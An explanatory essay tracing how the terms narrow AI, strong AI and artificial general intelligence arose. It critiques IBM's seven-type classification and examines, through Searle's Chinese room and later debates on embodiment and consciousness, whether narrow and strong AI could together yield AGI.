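# Narrow AI, strong AI and artificial general intelligence: what the terms mean and whether the first two lead to the third

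## What narrow AI, strong AI and AGI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Writers commonly sort these systems by the range of tasks they can handle. Narrow AI handles a limited set of tasks, and people have to rework it when the task changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. In popular use, "strong AI" is another name for AGI, but in philosophy it is the idea that a computer running the right program literally has a mind.

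Some people expect that building narrow AI and strong AI will eventually lead to AGI. What they mean by this depends on which sense of "strong AI" they have in mind. The terms are confusing because several people coined or borrowed them, over about twenty-five years, to mean different things.

### The founders' aim and the turn to single tasks

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to build machines that could handle language, think in abstract concepts, improve their own abilities and deal with problems that only people could then solve. They asked for ten men for two months, and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in that time. These are all broad abilities rather than specific tasks like chess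 or medical diagnosis. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarks that people took up the phrase "artificial intelligence" quickly, without a formal definition.

Researchers were confident at first. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* gives this forecast as typical of the first generation of AI researchers.

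The forecast failed. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that the computer scientist Pei Wang still updates, says that mainstream AI gradually moved from general-purpose systems to domain-specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had come to see how hard the general problem was. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described the same shift as one toward "performance programs", whose competence was highly specialised. Nilsson also thought that the field was about to return to general systems, and he predicted that the next general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. This is an early statement of an idea that can be called composition, which means building a wider system by connecting separate specialised ones.

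AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, gave a slightly different history in 2021. It describes AI research as having had two goals since the beginning, one narrow and one general. The 1955 list fits Nilsson's version better, though a field can have both goals at once and change how much effort goes to each.

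The turn back to general-purpose systems came later than Nilsson expected and started small. Wang dates the new calls for them to roughly 2004 to 2007. In his own 2006 conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that the mainstream worked on domain-specific problems when it ought to build general systems that adapt to their environment and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. About forty researchers attended a workshop on AGI that year. Since most of the field did not share their view, they started their own conference series in 2008 and journal in 2009. One of the organisers, Ben Goertzel (2007), found "distressingly little research" in the area, although he noticed that workshops on "human level intelligence" had begun to appear at mainstream conferences.

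Wang writes that many members of this group considered "AGI" to be the original AI, with a G added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives a similar account, in which the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated by how narrow the field had become.

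### Strong and weak AI in Searle's sense

By then, the philosopher John Searle had long since given "strong AI" a separate meaning. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes two views of the significance of computer simulations of human thinking. According to weak AI, which Searle also called "cautious" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program really is a mind.

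Searle defined strong AI as the claims that a programmed computer literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that its program thereby explains how people do the same. He did not object to weak AI, but he rejected both of these claims using the Chinese room thought experiment. He took it to show that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

In Searle's vocabulary, weak and strong AI are positions a person can hold about computers and minds, not classes of machine. It makes no sense to call a program "a weak AI", because one person could hold the weak position and another the strong position about the same program.

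The distinction doesn't depend on the range of tasks either, as Searle's main example shows. He took it from the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, who wrote a program to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader answers no, though the story doesn't state this. The program could give the same answer because it held a representation of what people know about restaurants. Searle reports that partisans of strong AI claimed this program literally understood the stories. If the strong AI thesis were true, a system could therefore be strong AI in the mind sense even if its knowledge covered little besides restaurants.

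### Narrow AI

AGI researchers seem to have got the term "narrow AI" from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked it up from one of Kurzweil's books. Goertzel's examples were Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, and the Stanford car that had recently won the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles. He described each as doing one thing very intelligently, with no understanding of context.

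In a Forbes essay that Treder (2005) quotes at length in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks, such as routing phone calls, landing airplanes and diagnosing heart disease. This definition covers both generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it does each one. A spelling checker that misses half the mistakes would fail the performance condition. Later writers have mostly dropped that condition, so "narrow" now describes generality alone, and a narrow system can be hopeless at its task or far better than any person.

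Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, offers something closer to a test. If the context or specification of a task changes a little, somebody generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. People mostly adapt by themselves and carry over what they learned in one setting to another. Researchers call this transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another.

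The test applies to the finished system, which can be much narrower than the method that produced it. The standard example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind's later programs in the same line needed far fewer human games, less knowledge specific to Go and eventually not even the rules in advance, but what each of them learned was still specific to its game. The AI100 panel distinguished DeepMind's general method for producing a player from the player itself, which could only play Go. Reports of progress toward general AI quite often depend on whether the reporter is describing the method or the finished system.

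### Artificial general intelligence

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. His argument depended on machines that could run factories and armies without people, so he defined the AI he meant as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

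Gubrud added that such systems need not resemble the brain and "do not have to be 'conscious'". They only had to be able to replace human brains in work such as organising a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. So Gubrud, in the first definition of AGI, explicitly set aside the question that Searle's "strong AI" was about.

Hardly anyone noticed the phrase. It entered circulation a few years later, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond (dated 2005 by Goertzel and 2006 by Wang). Their working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel said he knew this was too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded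 DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but found nothing better. He learned only afterwards that Gubrud had already used the phrase.

The name appealed to psychologists because it echoes "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, the common element that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel himself listed the name's weaknesses in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a 2011 note. No real system will be totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

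Wang distinguishes four ways people read the word "general" in AGI. Critics sometimes take it to mean that a system can solve all problems, which he says no AGI project has ever proposed. A widely accepted reading is that the system can solve all the problems people can solve. On a mathematical reading, it can solve every problem a computer could solve in principle. AIXI, the best-known model of that kind, has an exact definition, but no computer could run it. Wang himself prefers to mean a system that can *try* to solve any problem anyone can represent to it, though it may fail. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that by AGI they meant the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the proper experience.

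The second reading concerns what a system can do now, compared with people task by task, while the fourth concerns what it could learn, so a system that knows nothing yet might qualify. Goertzel's 2023 account is closer to the fourth, because he wants intelligence that does not depend on a specific set of tasks and that can apply what it has learned in settings very unlike those it has met. He uses a separate term, "human-capable AGI", for a system that can also do everything people can do. He avoids the more common "human-level AGI" because computers already far exceed people at arithmetic and much else, so any machine that matched people at every task would far surpass them at some.

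Large language models have made the word "narrow" awkward too. These are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. Goertzel regarded the models of 2023 as narrow, but he conceded that they do not look it, because their range is wide compared with any single human mind. He therefore proposed "closed-scope" as a better term for systems whose range of competence is fixed, however large it is. He argued that the range of language models is a subset of the tasks that people have already exemplified on the Internet. Whether that is still true is an empirical question. The term is useful because it distinguishes how wide a system's range is from whether the system can extend that range without help, which "narrow" does not.

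### How "weak" became "narrow" and "strong" became "general"

Kurzweil's Forbes essay contrasted narrow AI with "strong" AI rather than general AI. He described strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. The passage that survives on his own site, in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), is about computing power and brain scanning. He estimated that ten quadrillion calculations a second would match all the regions of the brain, and that such hardware would be within reach by 2020. The passage does not discuss understanding in Searle's sense, and Kurzweil used Searle's word "strong" to describe the range of a machine's intelligence.

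Goertzel and Pennachin knew this usage when they chose their title, and they had two objections to it. The opposite of "strong" is "weak", and Goertzel thought it needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil had got round this by pairing "strong" with "narrow", which struck them as a poor fit. They also knew that philosophers had already taken the term. (Goertzel's summary of Searle is slightly off, as it happens. He gives strong AI as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Searle's strong AI is a thesis about programs, and in the case he invented to refute it the behaviour is flawless.)

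The objections had little effect on popular usage. People came to treat "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms, probably because both were opposites of the same word once "strong" meant "general". IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* describes narrow AI as "also known as Weak AI" and AGI as "also known as Strong AI". The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Weak AI (Narrow AI)* equates the same terms. But another IBM explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, associates strong AI with consciousness, as Searle did.

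Merging these terms did some harm. "Weak AI" used to name a modest claim about research tools, which even Searle accepted, but it is now a label for products. Readers who know only the merged terms will easily mistake an argument against machine *understanding* for one against machines with wide abilities, or will assume that a machine with wide abilities must be conscious.

### The seven-type scheme

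The second of those mistakes appears in a scheme that company explainers use to introduce AI. The scheme lists seven types of AI, three defined by capability and four by function.

The capability types are narrow AI, general AI and super AI. Super AI, which researchers usually call superintelligence, far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. The functional types come from *The four types of AI*, a 2016 article for general readers by Arend Hintze, then an assistant professor at Michigan State University. Hintze was reacting to a White House report on AI, which he thought dealt almost exclusively with "the boring kind", machine learning for practical tasks. He argued that researchers would have to overcome the boundaries between four types of AI to build the machines that people imagine.

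His first type is the reactive machine, which forms no memories and responds only to the present. He calls Deep Blue the "perfect example" because, apart from a rule about repetition, it ignored everything that had happened before the current position. The second type, limited memory, covers systems that observe things over time. A self-driving car tracks the speed and direction of the cars around it, which it cannot identify from a single moment, but it does not build up lasting experience from these observations, as a human driver does over the years. Machines of the third type would have what psychologists call a theory of mind, meaning they would represent people and other creatures as having thoughts and emotions that affect their behavior. The fourth type would be self-aware.

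IBM puts the two lists together as follows.

| Type | What puts a system in it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Performs a single or narrow task | Siri; ChatGPT, according to IBM |
| General | Learns and performs any intellectual task a person can | None, according to IBM |
| Super | Reasons, learns and judges better than people | None |
| Reactive machine (under narrow) | Has no memory | Deep Blue |
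| Limited memory (under narrow) | Uses recent data, keeps no long-term store | Self-driving cars |
| Theory of mind (under general) | Understands the thoughts and emotions of others | None, according to IBM |
| Self-aware (under super) | Understands its own states; has emotions and needs | None |

The words in brackets are IBM's addition. Hintze did not connect his types with general intelligence or superintelligence. By placing them under the capability types, IBM adds two large claims: that a machine able to work out what people are thinking would belong with general AI, and that a superintelligence would have feelings. IBM offers no argument for either. It just describes super AI as having evolved far enough to feel emotions and have its own beliefs and desires. The table in *What Is Artificial Narrow Intelligence?*, an explainer from the online-course company Coursera, likewise describes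 superintelligent machines that "evolve to become self-aware". A definition doesn't need such claims. Gubrud's shows that one can specify what a machine must be able to do, in any amount of detail, and leave open whether it is conscious.

### Three systems in the scheme

Deep Blue, the chess engine that appears in both lists, is clearly narrow, but it is also superhuman at chess. This is slightly awkward for a scheme that runs from narrow through general to super as though the three labels were amounts of one thing. Narrow and general AI differ in range, while general and super AI differ mainly in performance, so a single scale leaves out systems that perform very well on a very small range of tasks.

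"Reactive" fits the engine less well than it first appears. A program that plays by the rules of chess has to keep some record of the past, because a player may not castle if the king has moved earlier in the game, even if it has since gone back. Chess engines also commonly store positions they have already examined, to avoid examining them twice. It is fair to reply that Hintze meant a different kind of memory, but then the type needs a definition that specifies which kind.

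The difficulty is greater with AlphaGo, which Hintze discusses under reactive machines alongside Deep Blue, though he defines the type by the inability "to use past experiences to inform current decisions". AlphaGo's play came from past experience. According to the AI100 panel, it learned from examples and, through reinforcement, from the results of games. It may have learned nothing during a match, but that is different from being unable to use past experience.

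The second case is a protein-structure predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape into which a protein folds from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold is narrow by any definition, and because it keeps no memory of earlier proteins, the functional list classes it with Deep Blue as a reactive machine. We seem to learn little from this grouping, because Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves with rules and evaluations that engineers had largely written for it, whereas AlphaFold learned from a large stock of known structures. AlphaFold's closer technical relatives are the language models. The AI100 panel mentions protein structures, along with text and images, among the kinds of data to which people had applied the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Yet the functional list puts AlphaFold and language models in different categories.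 It also ranks AlphaFold, which helped with a fifty-year-old problem in biology, below a car that remembers the last few seconds of traffic.

The third case is a current language-model agent, a large language model that can use tools to run programs, search the web, edit files and keep notes for itself while it works through a long assignment. IBM's explainer, in a copy from September 2026, classifies ChatGPT as narrow because it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat". This was a weak reason even when ChatGPT could only chat, because chat is a channel through which tasks arrive. Somebody can use the same chat window to translate a contract, debug a program and check a proof, and these are different tasks by any standard that counts chess and Go as different. For an agent, the description is also wrong about the channel, because an agent acts on files and websites as well as chatting.

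None of this makes the agent an AGI. Goertzel's argument about closed scope is a much better reason for calling a language model narrow, since it depends on the limits of the model's abilities and not on the interface people use. But IBM's definitions leave little room for partial generality. On its account, a narrow system "can't perform outside of its defined task", while an AGI takes up new tasks without people having to train the underlying model. An agent that reads the instructions for an unfamiliar piece of software and then uses it can take up some new tasks this way, but it handles others unreliably or not at all. Generality comes in degrees, and IBM's definitions put every system that falls short of all human tasks in one category, whether it can do one task or thousands.

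The functional list also fails to classify the agent. If the agent writes notes to a file and consults them a month later, it has a lasting store of past experience, which limited-memory systems, the second type, are supposed to lack. But keeping notes doesn't show that it has a theory of mind, which the third type requires, and the list has no type in between.

### Memory, other minds and consciousness in one list

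These cases are hard to classify because the four functional types are not based on a single criterion. The first two concern memory, but they do not distinguish between what training has left in the system, what the system keeps in view during one task, and what it retains from one task to the next. AlphaGo has the first kind of memory, a self-driving car as Hintze describes it has the second, and an agent with a notebook has all three. IBM's other example of a reactive machine, the Netflix recommendation engine, is ambiguous in the same way. IBM defines reactive machines as having no memory, but says that Netflix bases its recommendations on each customer's viewing history.

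The third type, theory of mind, is about social reasoning, a skill that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. Goertzel's list of the weaknesses of language models in 2023 includes "very limited theory of mind". That description makes sense only if theory of mind is a matter of degree, rather than a class that a system either belongs to or doesn't.

Hintze defines the fourth type, self-awareness, as systems that can form representations of themselves, but in the next sentence he writes that researchers will have to understand consciousness and build machines that have it. A phone that reports 20 per cent battery represents its own state, and an AI agent can report which tools it has and how much of its budget it has spent, but neither fact settles whether the phone or the agent has subjective experience. Simple forms of self-awareness have existed for decades if the term means self-representation.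 If it means consciousness, no test of what a system can do will establish it without a theory linking abilities to consciousness, and the type does not belong in a list of functions.

The order of the list still suggests a progression. Hintze calls the third type "more advanced" than the second and the fourth "the final step". He gives no argument for most of this, though part of it can be defended. Some memory probably does have to come before some social reasoning, because a machine must remember a conversation to follow what somebody believes over the course of it. That would make memory a precondition for such reasoning, but it would not show that improving a system's memory leads to a theory of mind, still less that a theory of mind leads to consciousness.

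The one place where Hintze does give a reason, it points the other way. He describes self-awareness as in a sense an extension of theory of mind, and offers the example of a driver who honks behind us. We assume the driver is angry or impatient, he says, because that is how we feel when we honk. If that is how people read each other, then knowledge of one's own states comes first and the understanding of others builds on it, which would put the fourth type before the third. (IBM's explainer has its own trouble keeping the two apart: the same paragraph about "Emotion AI", a theory-of-mind technology in development, appears under both headings.)

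Actual systems have not developed in the listed order either. The chatbots of early 2023 could answer some questions about what a character in a story believed, which is part of the third type, though researchers disagreed about how far this ability went. These chatbots generally kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so they still lacked the long-term memory that Hintze placed before the third type.

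## Whether "narrow AI plus strong AI gives AGI" is a coherent claim

Written out as an argument, the expectation that narrow AI and strong AI will eventually lead to AGI looks like this:

1. People will go on building better narrow AI.
2. People will build strong AI.
3. If people do both, the result will eventually be AGI.

Therefore, AGI will eventually exist.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. The meaning of "strong AI" determines whether the premises are true and whether we learn anything from the argument.

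### Strong AI as another name for AGI

In popular use, "strong AI" means AGI, so the premise that people will build strong AI already states the conclusion that they will build AGI. Narrow AI is then irrelevant to the argument. Anyone who doubts that AGI is possible will doubt the premise about strong AI for the same reasons, so the argument can't persuade them.

People who put it this way probably just mean that work on narrow AI will lead to AGI. That claim isn't circular, but it needs a reason to expect work on single tasks to produce broad abilities.

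### Strong AI as a program with a mind

Searle's strong AI is a thesis, so strictly speaking nobody can build it, but somebody might build a program that makes the thesis true, meaning that any computer running the program would literally understand things. Even then, AGI would follow only with a further premise linking having a mind to having a wide range of abilities.

One candidate premise is that anything with a mind can do nearly all the tasks people can. This is false if animals have minds, and Searle himself says we quite naturally attribute mental states to dogs, monkeys and apes. A weaker candidate is that adding understanding to a collection of narrow skills would let them work together as one general intelligence. This is more plausible, and it gives narrow AI a role. But it is an empirical claim about what produces a broad range of abilities, and the definition of strong AI does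 not support it.

IBM says that people often conflate AGI with strong AI because they take consciousness to be either a prerequisite or a consequence of general intelligence. Neither belief would establish that combining narrow AI with strong AI produces AGI. If consciousness is a prerequisite, AGI requires a mind, but a mind might still not be enough. If it is a consequence, building AGI produces a mind, but it doesn't follow that building a mind, even alongside narrow AI, produces AGI.

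### The Chinese room

Searle used the Chinese room to argue that no program could make the strong AI thesis true. He imagines himself, unable to read Chinese, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes alone. Then they give him a third batch, with more rules for which symbols to hand back.

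Searle doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. A script is background knowledge, for example about what happens in restaurants. To them, the English rules are the program and the symbols he hands back are answers. After some practice, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

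Searle concludes that if he doesn't understand Chinese by following the rules, neither does a computer running the same program, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that any system would come to understand Chinese by running. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Together, they imply that strong AI is false.

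Searle later gave a more abstract version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they specify how to manipulate symbols by shape. Minds have contents. For example, a belief about hamburgers is *about* hamburgers. Formal manipulation isn't sufficient for content, so programs aren't sufficient for minds. Searle uses the room to support the premise that formal manipulation isn't sufficient, which is the one his critics dispute.

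The most common objection is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant. Searle also objects that the same reasoning would credit his stomach with understanding, since at some level of description it processes information too, and he sees no principled way to distinguish the two cases.

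Some critics think that if Searle memorised the rules, his head would contain two minds. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't express Searle's memories or opinions. So if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence against it.

 

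Searle assumes that any understanding in his head would have to be his own, and his critics deny this. Their reply blocks his inference, but it doesn't show that the program understands anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate inconclusive.

For AGI, whether Searle's argument succeeds matters less than his starting assumption that the room's answers are flawless. If he is right, a program could converse about anything as well as a person and still understand nothing, so his argument sets no limit on what programs can *do*. He also held that brains are machines that think, and that an artefact with the same causal powers could think too. He denied only that running the right program would be enough for thought by itself.

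People can also ask whether a narrow program has a mind, as they did about Schank's restaurant program. Searle says in a note that he isn't attributing the strong claims to Schank, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank writing in 1978 that the program "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". Such understanding would be limited to those domains. Searle said his argument applied equally to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's words into questions.

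### Four combinations of range and mind

If the range of a system's abilities and its possession of a mind are separate matters, there are four combinations.

| | Without a mind | With a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A calculus solver; AlphaFold | Schank's program, if it really understood its stories |
| **General** | An AGI that works purely by running programs, if Searle is right | People; possibly some future AGI |

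"Mind" here could mean understanding or consciousness. Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding, and the Stanford entry notes that it doesn't directly support his later conclusion about consciousness. Someone could hold that running a program creates understanding but not consciousness, and the same system would then belong in different columns depending on which meaning is used.

Examples of narrow systems without minds are easy to find. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people, and to which few would attribute consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives AlphaFold as another example in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that won a 2025 Berggruen Prize. He writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has claimed AlphaFold is conscious, although its inner workings are rather similar to those of the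 chatbots that people do claim are conscious. He thinks people see them differently for a psychological reason, which is that we associate language with minds, and AlphaFold produces protein structures.

A narrow system that has a mind is harder to find. Schank's program qualifies only if strong AI is true. Animals are the usual evidence that minds don't need human abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that most animals do poorly at theory of mind and at thinking about their own thinking, yet are plausibly sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. But a dog is less narrow than a chess engine. It can learn its way around a new house without anyone reworking it, and it is narrow only by comparison with people. Animals therefore leave open whether a mind could exist in something as specialised as Deep Blue.

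People disagree about whether any general system lacks a mind. In 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards, according to an account by Erika Johnson of the university. Seth thinks that ordinary digital computers are very unlikely to be conscious. If all of them are right, general systems without consciousness already exist. Many people reject one claim or the other, though, and Seth notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes conscious machines already exist.

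Blindsight also provides some evidence from people. Damage to the brain's visual areas leaves a person able to respond accurately to things they report not seeing. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* cites this as a concrete case of ability separating from awareness. The separation is real but small, because it involves detecting and discriminating things in view, and the person is otherwise conscious. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) defends a much bigger claim, that machines could meet all our cognitive requirements without any experience, even though cognition and experience are connected in evolved organisms like us.

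General intelligence and having a mind probably seem to belong together because people are the one undisputed case of both. Seth argues that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness mainly about being, and that finding them together in people doesn't mean they go together in general.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body or a mind

Some writers think that not all of these combinations are possible, because a system couldn't have broad abilities without a body, or without understanding or consciousness.

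In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) argues that computers cannot achieve AGI, even in principle. He distinguishes AGI from strong AI and says it may even count as weak AI, since a machine could be general without being identical to a human mind. But he also insists that "advances in ANI [artificial narrow intelligence] are not advances in AGI". He therefore rejects the premise that narrow and strong AI will eventually produce AGI, as well as the conclusion.

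Fjelland's argument builds on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that much of human knowledge is tacit. A cyclist, for example, balances by steering through a series of small curves without knowing the formula that relates them to speed. Programmers can't write down rules that experts can't state. Fjelland concedes that neural networks weaken this point, since AlphaGo learned to judge positions that Go players could describe only as having "good shape". But he replies that Go is an idealised world. In the everyday world, people need to know what causes what, and correlations alone can't tell them, because if A is correlated with B then B is equally correlated with A. They find this out by changing one thing and watching what happens. Fjelland argues that computers can't do this because they have no bodies, don't grow up and don't belong to a culture.

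Fjelland borrows an example from Theodore Roszak to show what understanding requires. A skilled psychiatrist treats terrified patients who only get worse, and we understand why when we learn that the office is in Buchenwald. Fjelland says that no study of the patients' brain chemistry would have explained what was wrong, and that we can grasp it because we live in the same world as they did.

Part of Fjelland's evidence is now out of date. He had tried talking to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had repeatedly won an annual prize for the most humanlike program. It called his question about shaking hands dumb and couldn't explain why. In a test that researchers at San Diego reported in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. As Searle would argue, this doesn't prove understanding, but Fjelland had relied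 on the failure of such conversations to show that understanding was missing. His claim about intervention also looks too strong. An AI agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and inspects the result is intervening in something, even if only in a computer.

The claim about growing up in a culture is harder to test. Chen and colleagues respond to the claim that general intelligence requires a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had grown up with a working body and among other people. His example shows that someone can keep general intelligence with very little movement, whereas Fjelland's argument is about how people acquire it. Because language models never had a childhood, they may be a better counterexample, if they really are general.

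In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal claim that AGI requires a body. They also claim that a body is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly, since there is no agreed objective test. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because a machine without a body might have general intelligence before anyone was convinced of it.

Searle thought that a body would make no difference to understanding. He imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the symbols coming from its camera and some of his answers moving its arms. He would still be following rules about shapes, with no idea that he was moving anything. So even if broad abilities require a body, a machine with one might still lack a mind in his sense.

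Arguments that AGI requires consciousness often depend on how the terms are defined. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that AGI will need consciousness, but defines it as awareness of surrounding stimuli that helps with future decisions. A self-driving car arguably has such awareness already. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, includes consciousness in the description of AGI, which he says is "sometimes called strong AI", and lists consciousness and emotions among its supposed properties. Under that description, no demonstration of ability could establish that a system was AGI.

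*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats consciousness and general intelligence as independent in principle but correlated in the creatures we know. It then asks the more useful question of whether the correlation is an accident of evolution or has a deeper cause. If it has a deeper cause, the features that give rise to consciousness might also be the ones general intelligence needs, which is roughly the linking premise that the original argument lacks. The paper warns that the correlation is subject to confounding. One worry is that we judge which animals are conscious partly by how intelligently they behave.

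Functionalists have a different reason to expect wide abilities and a mind to occur together. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by the material that realises it. On the computational version of this view, the right kind of information processing is enough for a mind, and the same processing could also give a machine wide abilities.

This still doesn't make every capable machine conscious. A behaviourist thinks acting intelligently is enough for having a mind, but a functionalist also requires the right internal procedures, so two programs with identical abilities could differ in whether they have minds. A functionalist should expect an AGI to have a mind if the organisation that makes it general is also the kind that constitutes a mind. That is quite likely for a machine copied closely from the brain, but much less clear for one that has the same abilities and works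 differently.

Seth rejects the computational version. He disputes a thought experiment, associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that work exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and supposedly neither does their consciousness. Seth replies that such parts are impossible. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too. A functionalist can answer that the substitute has to copy only the functions that matter for the mind, and that clearing waste may not be one of them. Nobody knows which functions those are. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument for tying consciousness to life, and that his view is a minority one.

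### Two research programmes

On a third reading of the claim, "narrow AI" means research on building tools for particular tasks, and "strong AI" means research on modelling the human mind. The claim is then a prediction that the two kinds of research will together produce AGI. This is coherent, but "strong AI" is a poor name for the second kind. Searle called modelling the mind on a computer *weak* AI, and a researcher can do it without believing that the model has a mind.

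The history of the more general systems bears on this prediction, and so far it is mixed. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of highly simplified neurons could perform logical operations, and Seth describes today's neural networks as direct descendants of that work. But IBM points out that many of the most capable models use transformers, which don't strictly imitate the brain. The study of brains supplied an important idea, which engineers then developed with little reference to biology.

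The prediction is difficult to refute because "eventually" sets no deadline. It would be easier to test if its supporters specified what each kind of research is supposed to contribute. For instance, a system that became general without further help from models of the mind would count against the view that both kinds are necessary.

### What to expect and what to aim for

People also say that narrow and strong AI "should" lead to AGI, which can mean either that AGI is likely to result or that researchers ought to aim for it. We need evidence about technology to judge either claim, and to judge the second we also need to know who would benefit, what could go wrong and what else researchers could do with the effort.

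Fjelland reports the view of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, that computer power "cannot—and should not—replace human reason". It is easy to confuse the claim that computers can't replace human reason with the claim that they shouldn't, but each needs its own support. Fjelland himself thinks both that AGI can't be realised and that believing in it is harmful, because people who overrate technology and underrate human skill will replace things that work well with things that work worse. That harm could happen even if AGI is impossible.

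Someone can also consistently expect AGI and oppose it, or consider it unlikely and still think it worth attempting. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is about whether AGI should be the goal, as its title indicates.

Whether strong AI is worth pursuing also depends on which sense of the term is meant. Seth argues that nobody should set out to create conscious AI, because it would bring new beings into the world that could suffer, and because giving them rights would make them harder to control or shut down. His objection applies to building machines with minds and leaves open whether to build machines with wide abilities. If consciousness and wide abilities are independent, developers could pursue AGI and try to avoid consciousness, but if the same internal organisation produces both, they might create a conscious machine unintentionally.

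## The view that specialised systems add up to general intelligence

For work on narrow AI to produce AGI, skill at single tasks has to turn into a wide range of abilities. The most direct way would be composition, which means connecting specialised systems until together they can do nearly everything a person can. Nilsson expected something like this in 1995. Others go further and say that general intelligence is a large collection of specialised abilities that work together.

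### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, who helped write the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, came to this view by trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s he, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT connected a computer to a camera and a mechanical hand so that it could look at a structure of children's building blocks and make a copy. As Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind*, this took hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. No method worked well by itself. For instance, the robot could rarely work out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

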